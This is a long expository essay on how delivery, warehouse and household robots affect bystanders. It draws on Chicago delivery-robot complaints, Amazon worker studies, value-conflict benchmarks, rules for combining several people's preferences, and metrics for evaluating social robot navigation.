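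Office workers may have more chance to get to know a robot than travellers do. In *Encounters with indoor delivery robots*, Abe and Colombino (2024) analysed video from an office building with a fleet of delivery robots. People often seemed to treat the robots as social beings, but they found very little mutual engagement between them. Two colleagues who meet in a doorway can settle who goes first with a glance, but someone who meets a robot that neither gives nor understands such a glance may have to settle it alone.

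### Why people who notice a robot walk on

People can also notice that something is wrong and do nothing. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, researchers in Sydney built a robot that looked like a delivery robot, steered it by remote control to a puddle with leaves in it, and made it appear stuck. Two lenses opened on top, and anyone who looked inside saw a written question about whether the robot could safely continue. Later versions also waved a flag and beeped.

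The robot spent 15.5 hours at three places on a university campus. About 13,000 people went past, based on the researchers' estimates of foot traffic. A person or group helped on 29 occasions.

The researchers interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot but walked on. Nine had not realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it was in difficulty. Five of them thought they shouldn't interfere with somebody else's property, and three felt unqualified to help.

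The researchers asked about helping, not comfort, so their answers cannot be used to count how many people objected to the robot. However, the answers show that a robot can infer little when someone keeps walking, because a person who does not feel entitled to touch a robot or give it advice may also hesitate to tell it that it is in the way.

### Complaints about delivery robots in Chicago

Many residents of Chicago have objected to delivery robots. According to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), Coco Robotics started delivering food there in December 2024 and Serve Robotics followed in September 2025. Both operate under a city pilot programme.

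Josh Robertson, a Chicago resident, was pleased when he first heard about the delivery robots, but then one came towards him and his family while they were out walking. "We instinctively got out of its way," he says in CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. The robot's log might well have recorded a successful passage, but Robertson started a petition to pause the programme. By 8 December 2025, more than 2,350 people had signed it and more than 350 had submitted incident reports.

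The most common complaint was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing. Some people were also injured. Anthony Jonas told CBS News that he needed stitches after he turned a corner, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on the flag meant to make it visible.

In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*, a Serve representative defends the company's robots by saying they carry 1/3,000th of a car's kinetic energy. Kinetic energy affects how badly a moving robot could hurt someone, but a stationary robot can still block a crossing or trip a pedestrian. The companies also argue that robots make streets safer by replacing delivery cars, but someone on the pavement may compare the robot with a pavement without robots.

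In March 2026, robots from both companies crashed into bus shelters. Government Technology quotes Coco as saying that its robots had travelled more than a million miles without hitting such a structure before. That is evidence about collisions, but it is little evidence of how often people had to move out of the way.

On Monday 31 August 2026, a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots crowding a pavement. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) describes residents' frustration about blocked pavements. Coco apologised and said that an error had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station to start the day, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

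If this explanation is right, the company had to correct how it sent the robots out. Better passing behaviour would not have solved the problem, because each robot could have kept a comfortable distance from every pedestrian while the group still blocked the pavement. Such problems could become more common as fleets grow. In an interview with Connecticut Public (2026), the journalist Ainsley Harris said that Coco was talking about putting 10,000 robots on pavements and that Serve had already built 2,000.

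### Disabled pedestrians

Disabled pedestrians may be unable to make many of the adjustments seen in the English videos. Someone in a wheelchair cannot turn sideways to take up less room, and someone on crutches may not be able to stop suddenly without falling. A blind pedestrian may not know that a knee-high robot is there.

Robertson told CBS News that, according to reports his campaign had received, people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches were among those affected. This campaigner's summary, which is not a first-hand account, suggests that disabled people have had problems with the robots, but it does not show how many problems there were or how serious they were. The petition asks the city to publish its findings on safety and on accessibility under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

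Robots may also help some disabled pedestrians. Gioino (2026) reports in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* that Coco will share the obstacles its robots detect with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. Warnings about blocked pavements could be valuable, although a robot that stops in someone's path is also an obstacle. Information flows only from the robots to the pedestrians, so the robots do not learn how blind people would like them to behave.

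Engineers who train a robot on ordinary encounters could neglect disabled people even with an accurate record of every encounter. If 20 of a robot's 10,000 encounters were with wheelchair users, the robot could block all 20 and still have a success rate of 99.8 per cent. If some of them then chose another street, their share of the data would shrink and the success rate would rise. To notice the problem, an operator would have to seek out disabled pedestrians and report the robot's success rate with them separately.

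### What permits and complaints can do

City rules can limit a robot's behaviour before it learns. Coco and Serve told CBS News that their robots cannot exceed 5 mph (2.2 m/s), about 1.6 times normal walking pace, and that they slow down near pedestrians. Viewers of Song and colleagues' videos found 2 mph more comfortable, so a limit that keeps injuries rare may still be higher than the speed people find most comfortable.

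"Near" also has to be defined as a distance, because that distance determines how long a pedestrian has to react. A robot moving at 5 mph and a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.4 m/s approach each other at 3.6 m/s. If the robot starts to slow down at 2 m, the pedestrian has about half a second before they would meet at that speed, compared with 1.7 seconds if it starts at 6 m.

A requirement to yield would also be hard to enforce, because a robot could comply on every trip if pedestrians always moved out of its way first, as Robertson's family did. Inspectors would need to check who moved, as well as whether the robot stopped for people still in its path.

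In Chicago's robot pilot, the Department of Business Affairs and Consumer Protection licenses the companies and manages the terms jointly with the Department of Transportation (City of Chicago, 2022). The permit requires companies to report injuries. Both departments also review monthly reports from Coco and Serve, according to WBEZ (2026). While Chicago was preparing the pilot, Supply Chain Dive reported that officials would check complaints sent through 311, the city's non-emergency service. The pilot will end after May 2027 unless the City Council acts.

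Other cities have been stricter. Toronto banned delivery robots from pavements and cycle lanes in 2021, and San Francisco restricts them. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center asks whether new policies will set operating rules that suit people, standardise responses to incidents and limit how long companies keep data. It notes that results will depend on consistent enforcement.

People can say things in a complaint that they cannot convey by sidestepping a robot. A resident can explain that a robot blocked a wheelchair ramp, or object to having robots on the pavement at all. They can also complain days after an encounter, once they have thought about it. Onboard learning can adjust how a robot passes people, but it is normally built on the assumption that the robot should be there.

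People can also complain to someone with power over the robots' operator. In Chicago's 1st Ward, Alderman Daniel La Spata held a public meeting with the robot companies and then surveyed residents about letting the companies expand. Futurism's *You've Been Served*, citing the local news site Block Club Chicago, reports that the response was so negative that he blocked the expansion. The survey let residents influence where the robots could go, including places where the robots had no encounters to learn from.

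But the people who complain are not a random sample, because they have to know whom to contact and care enough to do it. Alderman Bill Conway, whose ward was the first testing ground, told Axios that his office had received only a handful of questions. Perhaps few people there minded the robots, or they complained elsewhere. Most of the petition's reports came from the North Side, where Robertson had handed out flyers.

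The 350 incident reports cannot be used to calculate a rate either, because nobody has matched them with the number of encounters. The companies' records could supply that number, but the Robertson family's encounter would appear trouble-free in a record based on collisions and stops. A city could check both sources by interviewing a random sample of people on the same streets, including those who have never complained.

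### Warehouse workers

A pedestrian who dislikes delivery robots can sometimes take another street, but a warehouse worker may have to share an aisle with robots all day, perhaps for years. Managers may keep the robots whatever the worker thinks of them. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper combine five studies of what Amazon workers want from robots that move carts, the largest of which had 24 participants.

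| Study | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Focus groups | 24 workers, half of whom had experience with the robot | Wrote down and discussed what they wanted |
| Observation | One of the researchers | Worked a shift moving carts, with no robots present |
| Experimental Platform B | 16 people | Followed and approached a robot, sometimes with a cart or pallet jack |
| Proteus | 8 workers and 3 general managers | Workers walked among three to six robots and described their thoughts; managers discussed the robots as a group |
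| Acting out encounters | 20 workers and managers | Played the parts of people and robots |

Workers cared most about how the robots moved. Above all, they wanted consistent movement, with few jerks, straight paths and a steady distance from the walls. Some didn't want a robot to behave differently because a worker was in a hurry. This is a challenge for robots that adapt to individuals, since adapting to one worker may make a robot harder for the next to predict.

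The focus groups wanted robots to stay 10 to 15 feet (3 to 4.6 m) away, especially when moving fast. Drawing on all the studies, Fraune and Knepper arrive at 6 to 10 feet (1.8 to 3 m), partly because heavy carts take time to stop. These distances are much larger than those in the corridor trials, but robots cannot always keep them when passing people. The walkways in the warehouse where the researcher worked were 1.2 to 1.8 m wide. Proteus is 0.8 m wide, so it would leave at most 1 m beside it. A robot there could stay that far ahead of or behind a worker, but it would have to wait elsewhere to avoid passing closely.

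Workers suggested much the same solution. They wanted a capable robot to detect when it and a worker were both approaching a tight passage, then move aside so the worker could go first. They also wanted it to give priority to people with heavy loads, a restricted view or limited mobility.

People in the warehouse already follow similar rules. During the observation shift, workers without a load moved aside for those with one, and workers with loaded pallet jacks gave way to carts because carts are harder to steer. Workers passed on whichever side had space, with very little preference for the right. A robot that had learned to keep right in a university hallway would therefore often pass on the wrong side here.

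Workers preferred robots to signal with indicators like those on a car. When they acted as the robot themselves, they waved or mimed a blinker to show which side they would pass on, and did not exaggerate their movements as a legible robot would. Many also wanted to know where a robot was heading, and one wrote that it should have a sign on its back with the number of its destination. A worker can use that information to choose a different aisle, whereas passers-by in a two-metre hallway had little use for it.

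Most of the groups that acted out encounters wanted a robot to stop briefly to show that it had seen someone. But in the airport, an unexplained stop confused people. Training may explain the difference, because a company can teach its workers what a short stop means, while an airport cannot train every traveller. Workers asked for training, particularly whenever the robots' behaviour changed.

Without such training, workers drew their own conclusions. One saw a robot stop abruptly for no apparent reason and decided that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person, but had no evidence that it could detect people. The stop made the worker feel more comfortable but no safer in fact, so a dangerous robot could score well if it were rated on comfort alone.

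The studies have limits that affect how much weight the requests deserve. One researcher coded all the answers, and the recommendations had not been tested on the robots. Participation was voluntary and anonymous, but the researchers worked for Amazon, and some workers may have been reluctant to criticise robots their employer had chosen.

### Getting used to robots or giving up

If people stop reacting to a robot after a few months, they may have got used to it or given up objecting. The corridor trials were too short to tell which.

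Opinions of robots in a community can improve or worsen. Robertson went from enthusiasm to opposition after meeting a robot in person. Other Chicago residents helped robots stuck in the snow, and Serve told Axios that people regularly ask to name one after a loved one. Dobrosovestnova, Vetter and Weiss (2024) interviewed 20 passers-by and vendors in communities with Starship robots. They argue that standard models of technology acceptance overlook how acceptance depends on people's identity and community and develops over time. The interviews can reveal such influences, but 20 are too few to establish how many people come to like the robots.

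Average comfort can also rise when nobody has changed their mind. If 70 of the 100 people who use a street rate their comfort at 6 out of 7 and the other 30 rate it at 2, the average is 4.8. If 20 of the uncomfortable people then start using another street, the average among those who remain rises to 5.5. The same could happen in a warehouse if workers who dislike the robots change jobs. To detect this, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and find out why some had left.

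Workers who stay may lower their expectations instead. In the sessions where people acted out encounters, most participants first assumed the robots were too simple to take them into account. They said they would be satisfied to adjust their own movements as long as the robots were predictable. When the researchers asked what they would want if the robots became smarter, they asked for right of way and six feet of space.

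Fraune and Knepper suggest that the workers were used to machines that could not adjust to people. The sessions did not compare new and experienced workers, so they cannot show that daily exposure caused the low expectations. But because the answers changed, researchers have a practical way to look for resignation by asking people what they would want from a better robot, as well as whether they are satisfied with this one. A robot trained only on the workers' first answers would drive in a straight line, and the workers would have to get around it.

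## When people near a robot want different things

Even if a robot knew exactly what everyone around it wanted, it could not always satisfy them all. One warehouse worker may want it to hurry while another wants it to slow down. At home, the owner may want the robot to bring a parcel upstairs while a visitor on the stairs wants it to keep away. Researchers have mostly studied such conflicts in simulated homes, so their results apply less directly to strangers in a corridor.

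### What robot models choose by default

Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built *RobotValues*, a collection of 8,707 household scenes in which a robot has to choose between actions that favour different values. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching and crying. The robot could mop the floor so that nobody slips, or it could try to comfort her.

The researchers generated the scenes in five steps:

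1. A program drew a person from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and noted details such as their age, country, household size and job. It added a room and a time of day.
2. A language model wrote a scene to fit these details, with a moment at which the robot had to decide and a list of the people the decision would affect.
3. A language model proposed 17 actions, each meant to favour a different value, such as privacy, efficiency or obeying the owner.
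4. For each action, a language model wrote what every stakeholder would think of it, in a sentence or two in the first person, and labelled their view as support, opposition, mixed or neutral.
5. A language model used these reactions to name the value that each action favoured, and an image generator drew the scene from the robot's viewpoint.

Another language model filtered the results. Two of the researchers checked about 100 of its decisions at each of four stages, and one looked through all the remaining images.

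The language model, rather than real people, wrote all the reactions to the actions, including those of the robot, which was listed as a stakeholder. The survey respondents supplied only their personal details, and their answers about values were not used. The model also had instructions to keep every action defensible from at least one stakeholder's point of view, so the scenes cannot show how often real people disagree or which side most of them would take.

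Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models used in robotics, leaving out closed general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. When asked for the most appropriate action, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's behaviour over privacy and the protection of sensitive information.

The researchers then told the models which value to favour. The models picked a correct action 65 to 80 per cent of the time when their earlier choice had already favoured that value, but only 13 to 25 per cent of the time when it had favoured a different one. Random choice would have scored about 20 per cent. A household that asked these models for more privacy could not have relied on getting it.

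This is harder to interpret because machine-written reactions determined which actions counted as correct. A model might choose an action that most people would consider private and still be marked wrong. The higher scores do not validate the labels, since a model could get them by repeating its first choice. After extra training on the labels, one model's accuracy on conflicting requests in new scenes rose from 18 to 78 per cent. This shows that the labels are consistent enough to learn, but a model that has learned them may only match other language models' outputs.

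Many of the scenes involve a conflict between values more than between people. Sixty-one per cent of the images show only one person, although someone outside the picture may also have a stake.

Ten of the values came from an earlier survey. In *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) asked 301 people in the United States and 435 in China to rate what a household robot should do in various situations. One was a fire or burst pipe while the owner was in the bathroom. On a seven-point scale, the American participants rated barging in above knocking first (5.35 against 4.32), while the Chinese participants rated knocking slightly higher (4.79 against 4.56). A robot that always put safety above privacy would suit the American participants better. However, the Chinese participants were about ten years younger on average, so culture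 may not explain the whole difference.

### Asking someone to move

A robot that can speak can involve people in settling a conflict. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models that controlled a simulated household robot and could talk to residents, whose replies came from a language model. In one kind of episode, someone on a phone call is standing in a doorway that the robot needs to go through. The robot passes if it asks to get by, or suggests who should go first, and then finishes its errand. It fails if it forces its way through or waits forever.

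In another episode, one resident asks for air conditioning in the living room, but another resident there has a cold and wants it off. The robot should explain the conflict and offer an alternative, such as cooling the first resident's bedroom.

Every model had its lowest success rate on the episodes about managing several people. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 77 per cent of them, compared with 83.5 per cent across the whole benchmark. However, the larger models adjusted to new instructions, unlike the models Han and colleagues tested. When Kim and colleagues reversed household rules, for example by having children served before elders, models still passed 56 of the 57 cases they had passed under the original rule. These rules were simpler than a request to put privacy above safety, but the result suggests that better models could follow a household's priorities once somebody has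 set them.

The benchmark can't be used to make that decision because its designers gave each episode one appropriate outcome. In the doorway episode, they assumed the robot should eventually get through. Asking is more considerate than pushing past, but the person on the phone still has to interrupt the call and move. A robot that asked every passer-by to make room would be polite, but it would still be putting its errand first.

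### Settling a conflict by weighing arguments

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which a robot compares people's reasons as well as what they want. In its example, a robot tests how frail older patients are. If a test goes wrong, a caregiver wants the patient to repeat it, but the patient would rather not.

Before the session, the caregiver and the patient each pick the reasons they agree with from a prepared list. The caregiver picks two: the robot sometimes measures badly, and patients should have a second chance. The patient's reason is being short of time. Each reason and each of the two options, "repeat" and "don't repeat", gets a base score between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 in this example. Every reason supports one option and attacks the other.

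For each option, the robot adds up the strengths of the supporting reasons and subtracts those of the attacking ones. If the total is *E* and the option's base score is *b*, then

strength = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *E*² / (1 + *E*²) when *E* is positive, and

strength = *b* − *b* × *E*² / (1 + *E*²) when *E* is zero or negative.

For "repeat", *E* is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The strength of "repeat" is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the strength of "don't repeat" is 0.4, so the robot chooses to repeat.

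Then the patient loses their balance during a standing test. This supports another argument, that the patient may fall, and raises its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. That argument attacks "repeat", so *E* becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The strengths are now 0.495 for repeating and 0.505 for not repeating, so the robot changes its decision.

This method lets anyone trace why the robot changed its decision, but the margin is tiny. If the caregiver had rated one of the two reasons at 0.7, *E* would have been +0.1 and the robot would have asked for repeats from a patient it had just seen lose balance. The result also depends on how many reasons each side gives, so one excellent reason can lose to three ordinary ones unless the scores reflect the difference.

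Civit and colleagues tested the method on every combination of present and absent arguments, with all base scores set to 0.5. No caregivers or patients took part.

| Who wants to repeat | Combinations | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| The caregiver | 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
| The caregiver, with fall-risk arguments removed | 8,192 | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

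The method looks very cautious partly because of how the researchers counted. Any of four warning signs activates the risk of falling, so that risk is present in 15 of every 16 combinations. If most real patients show no warning signs, the robot would choose to repeat much more often. The table shows how the formula behaves, but a trial would be needed to show whether patients and caregivers consider its decisions fair.

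Civit and colleagues note that a designer could give more weight to a caregiver's medical knowledge, but warn that this might override the patient's autonomy. A passer-by would be in a weaker position than the patient because they would never have seen the list of reasons. The robot could add arguments for people who have given none, such as "this person is using crutches", but its designers would have to think of those arguments in advance and decide how much weight to give them.

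### Three people and a two-metre corridor

How far a robot should stay from people is harder to settle than a choice between two options, because a compromise is always available and may suit nobody. Suppose Ana wants a robot to stay at least 0.5 m away, Ben at least 0.8 m and Carla at least 1.5 m. They walk down the same corridor at different times, and the robot cannot tell them apart, so it needs one distance for all three.

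| Rule | Gap | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.93 m | 0.43 m to spare | 0.13 m to spare | 0.57 m too close |
| Median | 0.8 m | 0.3 m to spare | just enough | 0.7 m too close |
| Most cautious | 1.5 m | 1.0 m to spare | 0.7 m to spare | just enough |
| Widest gap the corridor allows | 1.0 m | 0.5 m to spare | 0.2 m to spare | 0.5 m too close |

The corridor is 2 m wide, and the robot and each person take up 0.5 m. That leaves at most 1.0 m between them, so under the most cautious rule the robot can't pass anyone there. A person has to walk right against the wall to leave a 1.0 m gap, but can be 7 cm from the wall with a 0.93 m gap and 20 cm from it with a 0.8 m gap. Ana, who would be happy with 0.5 m, might have to walk against the wall so that the robot can keep a larger distance than she needs.

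The robot can pass Ana and Ben at 0.8 m. Moving over or even stopping would not satisfy Carla, because she would still have to walk past within 1.0 m of it. If the robot sees someone who might be Carla before it enters the corridor, it should wait outside, well away from the exit. She would need about 14 seconds to walk through a 20 m corridor at 1.4 m/s. Another route makes sense if it adds less time than that, or if so many people are coming that the robot would block the entrance while it waited.

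If the robot is already inside and cannot back out in time, it should keep to the wall and slow down. Slowing gives Carla more time, though it cannot widen the gap. With a gap of 1.5 m, the centres of Carla and the robot would be 2 m apart sideways. If both moved at 1.4 m/s, the minimum projected time to collision would be 2 × 2 / 2.8, or 1.43 seconds. With a gap of 1.0 m, the robot could give her the same 1.43 seconds by slowing to 0.7 m/s. Slowing helps only if Carla cares about time as well as distance, and the corridor trials provided only modest evidence that people do.

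If the robot waited for everyone because anyone might be Carla, it would lose about 43 seconds over three meetings. Only a third of that time would benefit someone who needed it. Whether the delay is justified depends on how much Carla minds a closer pass, which her preferred distance does not measure.

People may also exaggerate once they know the rule. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied robots that serve several people and warned that such strategic behaviour could make preferences harder to learn. If Carla asked for 3 m, the mean would rise from 0.93 to 1.43 m, close to what she really wants. The median would stay at 0.8 m, but it would also stay there if she truly needed 3 m, perhaps because she is unsteady on her feet. A rule that people cannot manipulate by exaggerating can also fail to accommodate an unusual need. The most cautious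 rule accommodates that need, but it lets one person keep the robot out of the corridor.

Mathematics can show what these trade-offs are without settling them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of ways to combine people's preferences, argues that stating a rule's properties makes its value judgements easier to see. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) asks who has the authority to pick the rule, since being able to apply several rules does not give an AI system the right to choose one. The manufacturer or the building's manager will probably choose the rule for a corridor robot, and Carla may never learn that there was a choice.

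### Should the user's wishes come first?

All three people are bystanders, and so far each has counted equally. The person who sent the robot may want it to ignore them all and hurry.

Some systems give the user priority by design. *COMMET* (2025) deals with household robots that find another person in the space they need or receive orders from someone other than the user. A language model chooses the robot's response by predicting what the user would prefer. In Patel and Chernova's *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a robot tries to increase the value of what its user achieves, minus the effort involved. The calculation includes other people only as influences on the user, so a visitor's discomfort matters only if it affects the user.

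The best argument for this priority is that the owner has paid for the robot and may have to answer for what it does, so they need to be able to direct it. If strangers' wishes counted equally, anyone could delay a delivery of medicine by standing in front of the robot.

Owning a robot does not give anyone rights over the people it passes. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) demonstrates a robot that learned which objects belonged to one user and then refused a second user's order to throw one away. The second user could give the robot orders, but had no authority over the first user's belongings. By the same reasoning, being allowed to send a robot down a corridor does not entitle a customer to let it crowd the people there.

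The user may not be responsible either. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich, a member of Germany's ethics commission says that responsibility is moving to the manufacturers and operators of automated cars. A customer who orders lunch by robot has even less control than a driver. If responsibility justifies priority, the company has a stronger claim to it than the customer.

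Many owners may not want their robot to put them first anyway. Li and colleagues asked people to imagine their own robot keeping to the right of a hallway and meeting someone walking towards it on the same side. Participants in both countries preferred the robot to give way, even though the other person was on the wrong side. They were even less willing to have the robot hold its course if that person was elderly or disabled.

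A different view is that everyone has equal standing in a shared space. The passer-by has as much right to the corridor as the customer, gains nothing from the delivery and never agreed to the robot. Germany's guidelines for self-driving cars take a similar position on unavoidable crashes, forbidding a car to discriminate by age, gender, race or disability, according to the World Economic Forum's *Germany has developed a set of ethical guidelines for self-driving cars* (2017). People with equal standing need not all get the same service. In *LUDIUS*, the robot should refuse a delivery person who asks for a towel. That person can still have a claim not to be pushed aside at the door.

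Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up to the first paper on multi-principal assistance games, formalise equal standing by having one robot try to maximise the sum of several people's payoffs. The main objection is that maximising a sum can mean sacrificing one person for small benefits to many. Suppose a robot's short cut saves 20 office workers ten seconds each but frightens one passer-by, who would accept a minute's delay to avoid the fright. The robot would take the short cut because the 200 seconds saved outweigh the passer-by's 60, even if it frightens the same person every day.

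The robot also has to know how much each person values each outcome. In the follow-up, people first do some of the work themselves, and their choices reveal what they want. They have a reason to choose honestly, because anyone who pretends to prefer a worse option ends up with it. This works if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions. It suits colleagues who share a job with a robot, but a passer-by does no such work, so the robot has little to learn from.

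A third position sets minimum protections for bystanders that no user may waive, and lets the user decide everything beyond them. City speed limits for delivery robots already work this way. The argument is that people can accept a risk or discomfort for themselves but not for a stranger. The definition of misalignment in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* partly supports this, since under it a user's good intentions do not excuse the robot. Minimum protections are also practical because a robot can apply them to people without information about their wishes.

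It is hard to decide how large the minimum gap should be and who should set it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report who defines a safety limit and whether it suppresses some groups more than others. A minimum gap of 0.8 m would satisfy Ana and Ben but leave Carla uncomfortable, while one of 1.5 m would keep the robot from passing anyone in the corridor. If a resident who uses a wheelchair depends on the robot for groceries, the 1.5 m minimum would protect Carla but make it harder for that resident to get food.

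For robots that meet strangers, a minimum still seems the best starting point of the three, because the other two need either a considerate user or a reliable measure of what strangers want. In this corridor, instead of setting a single distance, the minimum could require the robot to wait outside when it can and otherwise to keep to the wall at 0.7 m/s. The user could then choose the route and the delivery time, but not pay for a faster pass.

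## Testing whether a robot serves bystanders

If a building manager makes a robot wait outside a narrow corridor or keep to the wall, someone still has to check that people there are better off. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed advice on this in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*. They wrote it after a 2022 symposium, and ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction published it in 2025.

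### What the guidelines cover

Francis and colleagues count a robot as social if it reaches its goals while adapting "so the experience of agents around the robot is not degraded". They break this down into eight principles:

- Safety: do not harm people, other robots or the surroundings.
- Comfort: do not cause annoyance or stress.
- Legibility: behave so that others can tell what the robot is trying to do.
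- Politeness: be considerate, for example by not cutting people off.
- Social competency: follow local norms, such as which side to pass on.
- Understanding others: predict what people will do and make room for it.
- Proactivity: take the initiative when two parties are stuck, for example at a doorway.
- Context: give the other seven principles the weight that suits the situation.

A hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can therefore put speed above politeness. The guidelines don't specify how to set these weights, and a company that sets its own could also treat a lunch delivery as urgent.

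The definition covers everyone near the robot, whether or not they agreed to be there. It is stricter than Singamaneni and colleagues' definition, which requires a socially aware robot to protect people and be designed to minimise disturbance and discomfort. A designer could meet their requirement without asking anyone how they felt. To show that nobody's experience got worse, researchers would have to compare the same place with and without the robot.

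The measures that Francis and colleagues recommend are less ambitious. They include 19 that software can calculate from recorded movements. Thirteen mainly describe the robot's own performance, such as whether it arrived, how long it took and how sharply it accelerated. Of the other six, two count collisions with people or robots, and three measure how close the robot came to people in distance or time. The last one measures how long others take to reach their goals, but it covers only "cooperative agents", and pedestrians who have not agreed to cooperate hardly fit that description.

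The guidelines also propose "scenario cards", which describe a situation precisely enough for different laboratories to recreate it. On the card for a head-on approach, a person and a robot move towards each other in a space wide enough for both. The card lists comfort and politeness as measures of quality, but the only failures it lists are hitting the person and running out of time. A robot could therefore frighten the person and still complete the scenario successfully. The cards are still useful for bystander research because researchers can look for the same situation in street recordings and check whether people behave there as they do in the laboratory.

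Francis and colleagues recommend a cycle of studies in which researchers find common or dangerous problems by watching robots in real places, recreate them in the laboratory, and test solutions there before going back. They also recommend using simulation to weed out bad policies and surveying people once the robot is reliable. They consider ratings from people who experience an encounter the gold standard, and note that a passer-by may care mainly about discomfort while someone receiving an object wants to know more about the robot's movements.

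That remark is one of the few that distinguish passers-by from other people. The guidelines describe field studies as involving pedestrians who have received no instructions, but the guideline on consent refers to "participants" and does not explain how to obtain consent from someone who is only walking past.

### Adding predictability and misalignment

In October 2026, Pagliarani and colleagues proposed ways to measure legibility, which is one of the eight principles, and predictability, which is not. Their measure of predictability is

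predictability = log P(whole path | real goal) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of steps in the path. Legibility is the average probability that observers assign to the robot's real goal as they watch, with more weight on the early moments. Suppose the weights for three successive seconds are 3, 2 and 1. If observers give the correct passing side probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, legibility is (1.5 + 1.8 + 0.9) / 6, or 0.70. If they are 90 per cent sure from the start, it is 0.90.

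The predictability measure can hide a brief fright because it is an average. Suppose a path has 100 steps, and people's expectations give 99 of them a likelihood of 0.5 and the other, a sudden lunge, a likelihood of 0.0001. The average log-likelihood is −0.78. A robot that never lunges, but whose every step has a likelihood of 0.45, scores slightly worse at −0.80. Pagliarani and colleagues recognise that one unexplained lunge can outweigh many normal trials, and recommend also reporting rare and extreme behaviour.

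Bystanders also pose a problem because they rarely correct the robot. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest estimating what people expect by scoring a path higher if people would probably let it continue, and paths that nobody corrected can serve as good examples. If the software counted every uncorrected pass as good, a robot that crowded silent strangers would appear to be doing what they expected. The researchers call their estimates proxies and want others to check them against people's own reports. They also recommend measuring "protective withdrawal", which a bystander can show without any authority over the robot.

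*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (September 2026) includes discomfort in safety evaluation. It sorts risks into hazards that depend on context, misalignment and deliberate misuse. Perceived safety falls under misalignment, so a robot that never hurts anyone can still fail by making people feel unsafe. The paper also separates misaligned reasoning from misaligned action. A robot might plan to give a pedestrian plenty of room and then pass at 30 cm, so a test has to measure how the robot actually passes rather than rely on its plan. The paper's example of perceived safety is an end-user who cannot predict how a robot will respond to a command. A bystander, who has given no command, may know even less about what to expect.

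### What each instrument can miss

Researchers have five main ways to find out how a robot affects people.

| Instrument | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Link to felt comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort questionnaire | How people say they felt | Anyone who refuses or whom nobody asks | Direct, but wording and familiarity affect the answers |
| Movement measures | Distance, detours, braking | Fear in people who keep walking or cannot move away | Modest, and sometimes absent |
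| Simulated crowds | Collisions and delays over thousands of runs | Reactions that the programmers left out | None without ratings from real people |
| Complaints | Serious problems and objections to having robots at all | People who have given up or do not know whom to tell | Strong for the person complaining, but gives no rate |
| Field observation | Blocked doors, interrupted work, people making room | Feelings, reasons and people who stayed away | Depends on interviews |

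Even a questionnaire can measure something slightly different from comfort. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* uses the discomfort questions from the Robotic Social Attributes Survey, in which people rate how closely they associate the robot with words such as "scary" and "awkward". A resident might find a delivery robot neither scary nor awkward and still resent having to walk around it every morning.

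Francis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check that a survey measures what it is supposed to. None of the nine benchmarks they reviewed used a validated questionnaire. In the one that came closest, researchers had improved the questions using Cronbach's alpha, which shows whether answers to different questions rise and fall together. But people can answer questions about politeness consistently without revealing whether they were afraid.

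Movement measures take less effort to collect than surveys, and *Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they match people's opinions. Seventy people watched top-down animations of 24 real encounters and rated how unobtrusive, friendly, smooth and far-sighted the robot was. Measures of distance correlated with every rating except smoothness. Total turning did not correlate with smoothness either, though the researchers had expected it to.

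The researchers also had a program group the encounters twice, once by the ratings and once by 11 movement measures. The two groupings scored −0.04 on an index where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groups. The best combination of measures raised the score to 0.54, but they had tried 2,047 combinations on 24 encounters, so some would have matched fairly well by luck. The raters had also never been in the room with the robot.

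A follow-up, *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026), measured bystanders' experience more directly by having people walk near the robot and then rate it. It compared eight controllers in eight situations, running each combination five times. When the robot had to turn into a narrow passage as someone came out, the two controllers that kept the largest average gaps (0.83 and 0.60 m) received the lowest overall ratings, 2.38 and 2.44 out of 5. The highest-rated controller, at 3.85, kept an average gap of 0.50 m. But when the robot overtook someone, the controller that came closest, at 0.23 m, received the lowest rating.

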